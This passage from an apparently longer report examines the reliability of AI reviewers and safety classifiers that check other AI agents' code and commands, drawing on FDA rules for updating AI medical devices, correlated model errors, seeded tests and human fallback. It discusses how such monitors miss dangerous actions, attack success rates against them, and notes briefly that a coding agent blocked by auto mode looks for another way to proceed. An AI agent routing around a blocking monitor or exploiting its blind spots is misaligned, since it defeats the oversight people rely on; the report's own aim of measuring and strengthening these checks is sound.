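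How much people's blind spots differ from an AI's depends on the work. AI reviewers of papers for Nature-family journals overlapped more with each other than with human scientists, but Anthropic's testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands as auto mode.

### People share errors too

The programmers who made overlapping errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment were all human, so replacing a human reviewer may not mean losing an independent check. A reviewer who trained at the same company as the author may have learned the same bad habits. Kohli's figures suggest that people's errors overlap less than models' do, since the human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges by the same measure. But that comparison favours people, because the answers counted as right were the majority view of the same kind of annotators.

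A much stronger reviewer can also be worth having even if its mistakes overlap with the author's. Suppose a human misses half of an author's errors, whatever their kind. An AI reviewer misses 10% of errors in general but 30% of this author's, because the author is a similar model. The AI still lets through fewer of the author's errors than the human does. If the human missed only 20%, the AI would be the worse choice.

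Better models alone may not solve the problem. Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more capable models make mistakes that are more alike. A more capable author may also leave errors that are harder for any reviewer, human or AI, to find. If a company upgrades both the author and the reviewer, the author could therefore make fewer errors while the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

### Measuring misses on the author's own errors

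To decide on a substitution, an organisation needs to know the reviewer's *conditional miss rate*, the share of the actual author's dangerous errors that the reviewer lets through. A general test set can't measure this rate. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a verifier can be excellent on random errors and still accept many of the errors made by the model it is checking.

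Seeded tests have the same weakness if the seeds come from somewhere else. Even Song's planted errors, which Claude itself inserted according to Song's records, were errors that it introduced on request. The ones that get past a reviewer of the same model are more likely to be those that it makes without recognising them. A better test would use the author's unintended errors:

1. Give the author a large number of past tasks whose results the organisation can check thoroughly, for example with long test suites that the author never sees.
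2. Keep every result that contains a dangerous error, before any reviewer has filtered them.
3. Mix these with sound results, and have the AI and the existing human reviewers judge them all separately under normal working conditions.
4. Compare the two miss rates against a margin fixed in advance, separately for each serious type of error.

Suppose the author makes 600 dangerous errors in 20,000 tasks. The human reviewers miss 120 of them (20%) and the AI misses 210 (35%). The AI fails this test even if, on a general test set, it missed only 5% of the errors and the humans missed 20%. The false-alarm rates on the sound results show whether the humans or the AI did well only by blocking too much.

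The thorough check in step 1 will also have gaps, and an error that escapes it will look like correct work. People who write the test suites should therefore work from the purpose of each task, not from the author's solution. The result also applies only to one pairing of author and reviewer. If the company replaces the model that writes the code, different errors will reach the reviewer, and its miss rate may change even if the reviewer hasn't.

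## Medical devices: equivalence after each model update

A test result for an AI reviewer applies to one version of the reviewer checking one author's work, and a company may replace both within months. Medical device makers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. When they change a product already on sale, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide how much they must prove again, and it now has specific guidance for devices that contain AI.

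### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Many devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows *substantial equivalence* to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A device with no predicate goes through the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

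Once cleared, a device can serve as the predicate for the next one. Critics object that small, acceptable differences can add up over successive devices until the latest is very unlike the first, without anyone having compared the two directly.

Suppose a program misses 10% of dangerous cases, and each update is allowed to miss up to 1 percentage point more than the version before it. After five updates the program could miss 15%, or 150 of every 1,000 dangerous cases instead of 100, even though every update passed its test. If the maker had compared each update with the original, using the same 1-point margin, the second update would have failed at 12%.

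When an AI has replaced a person, the comparison should also include the person's miss rate. Suppose the human reviewer missed 10% and the first AI version missed 12%, the most that a 2-point margin allowed. If five updates each added 1 point, the AI would miss 17%, although the organisation had accepted no more than 12%.

These totals are the worst the rule allows. With the significance level and power used earlier in the report's sample-size formula, an update that really loses the full point has a 5% chance of passing, but one that loses half a point passes about a third of the time. A maker can also keep testing new candidates until one passes. If it runs separate tests on 20 candidates that are each a full point worse, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

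In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated chains of model updates and called the gradual decline in performance "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. Their margin was 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. In one simulation, each new version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but every pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. After ten updates, both would be down 6.25 points. A policy that compared each version only with the previous one consistently allowed this decline.

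In another simulation, the versions first improved and then alternately declined and recovered. Policies that compared a new version only with the original did badly, because once a program had become much better than the original, a poor update could undo most of the improvement and still pass. The policies that worked required a new version to be acceptable against *every* version approved before it. In the simulations, this requirement blocked few improvements. Feng and colleagues mostly assumed that the patients stayed the same, and they warn that error rates are extremely hard to control if the ranking of versions keeps changing over time.

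### The predetermined change control plan

Under a law passed in December 2022, a maker can ask the FDA to authorise future changes together with the device by describing them in a *predetermined change control plan*. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make any change that follows it without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the guidance in force in late 2026, recommends the same three parts for a plan as the 2024 version, which describes them in detail.

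The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining the model on more data or accepting images from another brand of scanner. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether the changes will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release the update for each change. The maker sets the pass criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. If a version fails because of the planned change itself, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version.

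The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and describes both how one change affects another and the cumulative effect of them all.

The FDA recommends that makers compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. This would stop the five-step decline in the example, but unlike Feng and colleagues' policies, it would still allow an earlier improvement to be lost. Suppose the miss rate falls from 10% to 5% and then rises by one percentage point with each update. It could return to 10% with every version passing both comparisons. A maker could prevent this by also comparing each version with the best one so far.

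The baseline can also change when the maker next applies for clearance, though a plan keeps it fixed until then. If another company uses a device with a plan as its predicate, it must compare its own product with the version cleared before any planned changes. But once the FDA clears the modified device in a later submission, that version can become a predicate itself.

The guidance isn't binding, but the plan has legal force once the FDA authorises it. If a maker departs from its plan, its device generally becomes illegal to sell.

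### Changes inside and outside a plan

In November 2025 the FDA cleared a2z-Unified-Triage with a change control plan. The program analyses CT scans of the abdomen. According to Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage*, a summary of the public record, the test for inflamed gallbladders used 675 cases. The program had to score above 0.95 on a measure called AUC, and it scored 0.985. That score means that, given one scan with the condition and one without, the program ranks the scan with the condition higher 98.5% of the time.

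Under the FDA's general rules, a plan for a device like this could let the maker retrain it on more scans or add new scanner models, as long as each version passed the agreed tests. If the software began to clear scans without a radiologist, its intended use would change and the maker would need a new submission. The tests would also need more than the original AUC threshold of 0.95, because a later version with an AUC of 0.96 would pass it but rank 4% of pairs wrongly instead of 1.5%.

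A hypothetical example from the FDA shows how even an apparent improvement can fall outside a device's plan for model updates. A program in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. If a retrained version meets both conditions, the maker can release it without a new submission. Another retrained version has the same accuracy as before but can also predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

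The current FDA guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Regulators elsewhere may adopt similar rules, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for predetermined change control plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

### When somebody else changes the model

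A change control plan works best when the maker decides when to retrain the model, but makers of products built on language models often depend on a supplier that releases and retires models on its own schedule.

The FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that one of the FDA paper's 26 questions concerns changes that the model's developer initiates. The FDA paper suggests retesting a modified device on the same abilities as before its release. It also specifies testing the finished product as configured for use, rather than the underlying model alone. The same applies to an AI reviewer, because its verdicts depend on its prompt and the information it receives as well as on the model.

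None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is neither draft nor final guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft generative AI guidance over the following 12 months and to finalise separate guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use.

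AI reviewers of code and commands change much faster than these rules. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic published its comparison of auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review, which used the versions available on July 17. According to a footnote, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before publication, which "could change the results". The 5.83% success rate for attacks on Auto-review therefore applied to an older version by the time it was published.

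A vendor can also withdraw the model a reviewer runs on. Daniel Vaughan's *When Policies Change Probabilities*, a blog post about configuring Codex, reports that OpenAI deprecated GPT-5.4 on August 31 for people who use Codex through a ChatGPT account. Auto-review's published results, including 90.3% recall on overstepping agents, came from a reviewer running on GPT-5.4. OpenAI may keep the model for its own reviewer after withdrawing it from these users, but if it switches to another, it will have to measure recall again.

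An organisation that relies on an AI reviewer has at least four kinds of change to watch for:

| What changes | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier retires it | Everything |
| The prompt | An engineer adds a warning about database changes | Everything |
| The policy | The company decides that agents may never publish internal code | Everything, after correcting the answer key |
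| The work under review | A new coding agent starts writing the commands | The reviewer's miss rate on the new agent's own errors |

### Why a small edit can have distant effects

Retesting everything seems excessive when the only change is one sentence added to a prompt. With conventional software, engineers use change impact analysis to avoid this. If they edit a function that checks dates, they can trace which other parts of the program use it. If the password code doesn't use it and shares no data with it, they have good reason not to retest the password code. Conventional software has a structure that engineers can trace, although they sometimes miss a hidden connection.

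A trained model has no comparable boundaries. It uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to process many different inputs, so retraining it to catch more database deletions can also change its verdicts on leaked passwords. Editing the prompt can have a similar effect because the model processes the whole prompt with each item. Engineers who add a sentence to the prompt can't list the verdicts it will change.

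Daniel Vaughan describes an experiment by Kudum and colleagues that isolates the effect of the policy. Four AI reviewers estimated the chance that each of 720 code changes would fail. The researchers kept the code and the evidence the same and changed only the prompt's description of how bad a wrong approval would be, from as bad as a wrong rejection to ten times as bad. This should not affect the chance that the code fails, but the average estimate moved by 9.6 percentage points for one reviewer and by 7 to 8 points for two others.

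The fourth reviewer's average estimate hardly changed between the two prompts, but its individual estimates were identical only 11.5% of the time. Although some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, they still show that many verdicts can change while the average stays stable. For example, if a company rejects code with an estimated risk above 50%, a shift from 45% to 55% reverses the decision.

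Anthropic's work with Apollo Research shows the same thing in an update that clearly helped. If a classifier missed 120 of 1,000 attacks before the update, then at the rates Apollo measured, the update would fix about 60 of those misses and introduce about 18 new ones, lowering the total to about 78. A team that retested only the 120 old failures would see the 60 improvements and none of the new misses.

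Engineers can restore some of the missing boundaries by moving decisions out of the model. Kudum and colleagues had the model estimate only the risk, with no information about costs, and combined its estimate with one from a second model. Ordinary code then rejected a change if the estimated risk was above:

cost of a wrong rejection ÷ (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong rejection)

If both errors are weighted equally, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong approval is weighted ten times as heavily as the opposite error, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. Changing the weights changes only the threshold, so the company can calculate the new miss rate from stored estimates without running the model again.

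This design reduced the average loss when wrong approvals and wrong rejections counted equally. When a wrong approval counted ten times as much, it rejected every change, because the estimates weren't good enough to identify any code as safe enough to approve. The separation made policy changes easier to analyse, but it didn't make the reviewer accurate, and it doesn't help when the model itself changes.

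### Fixed versions and worn-out tests

The simplest remedy is to stop the reviewer from changing. A company can ask its supplier to keep serving one version and to give notice before withdrawing it, as Innolitics advises device makers to do. The old test results then still apply to the same kind of work. But a fixed reviewer can fall behind as new coding agents make different errors and attackers learn its weaknesses. Refusing a better version also lets through errors that the new version would have caught.

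Suppliers may also change a model without announcing it. Innolitics has proposed running the same test every night to catch this. If the AI reviewer normally gives repeatable answers, even one changed verdict is a sign that something has changed, though not necessarily for the worse. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since the model may now give different verdicts on items outside the test.

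A test set that an organisation reuses for years gradually becomes less reliable. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a prompt on the same 300 dangerous items, and every version has a true miss rate of 10%. If the errors are independent, the best version will on average appear to miss only about 7%, by chance. The team will choose that version, and it will miss 10% in use. Similar prompts make similar errors, so the real gap would be smaller, but it grows with every round of selection. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it.

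Another weakness of public tests is that a language model may have seen the answers in training. A team can protect its own test by keeping some items secret until the final decision and regularly replacing others.

New test items make it harder to keep the original version as the baseline. To compare a later version with the original on these items, the team has to run the original, which the supplier may have retired. If so, the team has only the original's outputs on old items, which later versions may have been tuned to pass. It can still give the new items to human reviewers, if it has any who still review regularly.

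### Running the old and new reviewers together

Another way to check an update is *shadow deployment*, one of the suggestions in the FDA's discussion paper. The old version keeps making the decisions while the new one reviews the same work and only records its verdicts. The new version therefore cannot cause harm during the trial, and the test uses real work rather than invented cases.

It also takes little work to analyse, because only disagreements affect the comparison. If the two versions disagree on 150 of 10,000 code changes, experts need to examine only those 150 to find out which version did better.

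Such a trial is poor at comparing miss rates when dangerous changes are rare. If one change in 1,000 is dangerous, those 10,000 changes contain about ten dangerous ones. A version that misses 10% of them would miss one on average, and a version that misses 20% would miss two, which is too small a difference to detect reliably. Running the versions side by side is much better at revealing a jump in false alarms or a gross failure, such as a new version that approves every change in one programming language.

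A test in which the new reviewer's verdicts have no effect also can't show how people and agents respond to them. When auto mode blocks a command, the agent looks for another way to proceed. In the test, the new reviewer's verdict doesn't block the command, so it never has to judge that second attempt.

### Seeded tests after release

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release tests one version at one moment, while monitoring continues to find failures that nobody predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring, but a company that relies on monitoring discovers a bad update only after it has reviewed real work.

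Seeded tests can take months to detect a small rise in the miss rate after an update. Suppose testers seed ten dangerous items a day. If an update raises the miss rate from 10% to 20%, they need about 70 items, or a week of testing, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the rate rises only to 12%, they need about 1,500 items, or five months. A supplier that updates the model every month would have replaced it several times by then.

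Companies therefore need a large test set to catch small losses before release, although seeds can catch large ones during operation. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that device makers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product.

### Whether people can take the job back

If monitoring shows that an update has failed, the first choice is usually to return to the previous version. The FDA asks makers whether they have criteria and a plan for doing this. Returning works only while the previous version is still available and suits the work.

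The other choice is to return the job to people, as Claude Code does automatically after repeated blocks by its classifier. That rule helps when the classifier is too strict, but not when an update makes it too lenient, because a classifier that approves everything never triggers the rule. A rollback rule for safety would have to depend on missed dangers, so somebody would have to keep measuring them.

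People may also do worse than the faulty AI. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. If an update raised auto mode's miss rate from 11% to 30%, going back to approvers like them would nearly triple the misses, while going back to a careful developer who misses 5% would cut them to a sixth. To choose between the AI and human review, an organisation needs to know its own reviewers' current miss rate. A figure from before the AI was introduced may be out of date if the reviewers have lost practice. Anthropic's announcement reports no test of how well users judge commands after months in auto mode.

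Staffing may be the harder limit. Meta's RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 code changes in a day. At six minutes each, human review of that many changes would take 2,500 hours, or a full eight-hour day for more than 300 reviewers. The Swedish breast-screening programme could return to ordinary double reading more easily, because radiologists there still read every image, but this would require about 79% more readings than the AI-supported method did in the trial. If the programme had cut radiologist posts by then, it could not refill them in a week.

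An organisation can find out whether its fallback works by rehearsing it. For a few days each quarter, people could take over a random share of the AI's work, with dangers planted in it, and work to the same deadlines as the AI. The rehearsal would measure their speed and miss rate, give them practice, and provide a new human baseline for the next update.

If human reviewers can't keep up, the organisation needs another fallback. A software company can hold back all but urgent changes until it has repaired the AI reviewer. A screening programme can't postpone mammograms for long without delaying the diagnosis of some cancers, so it has more reason to keep enough trained readers on staff.
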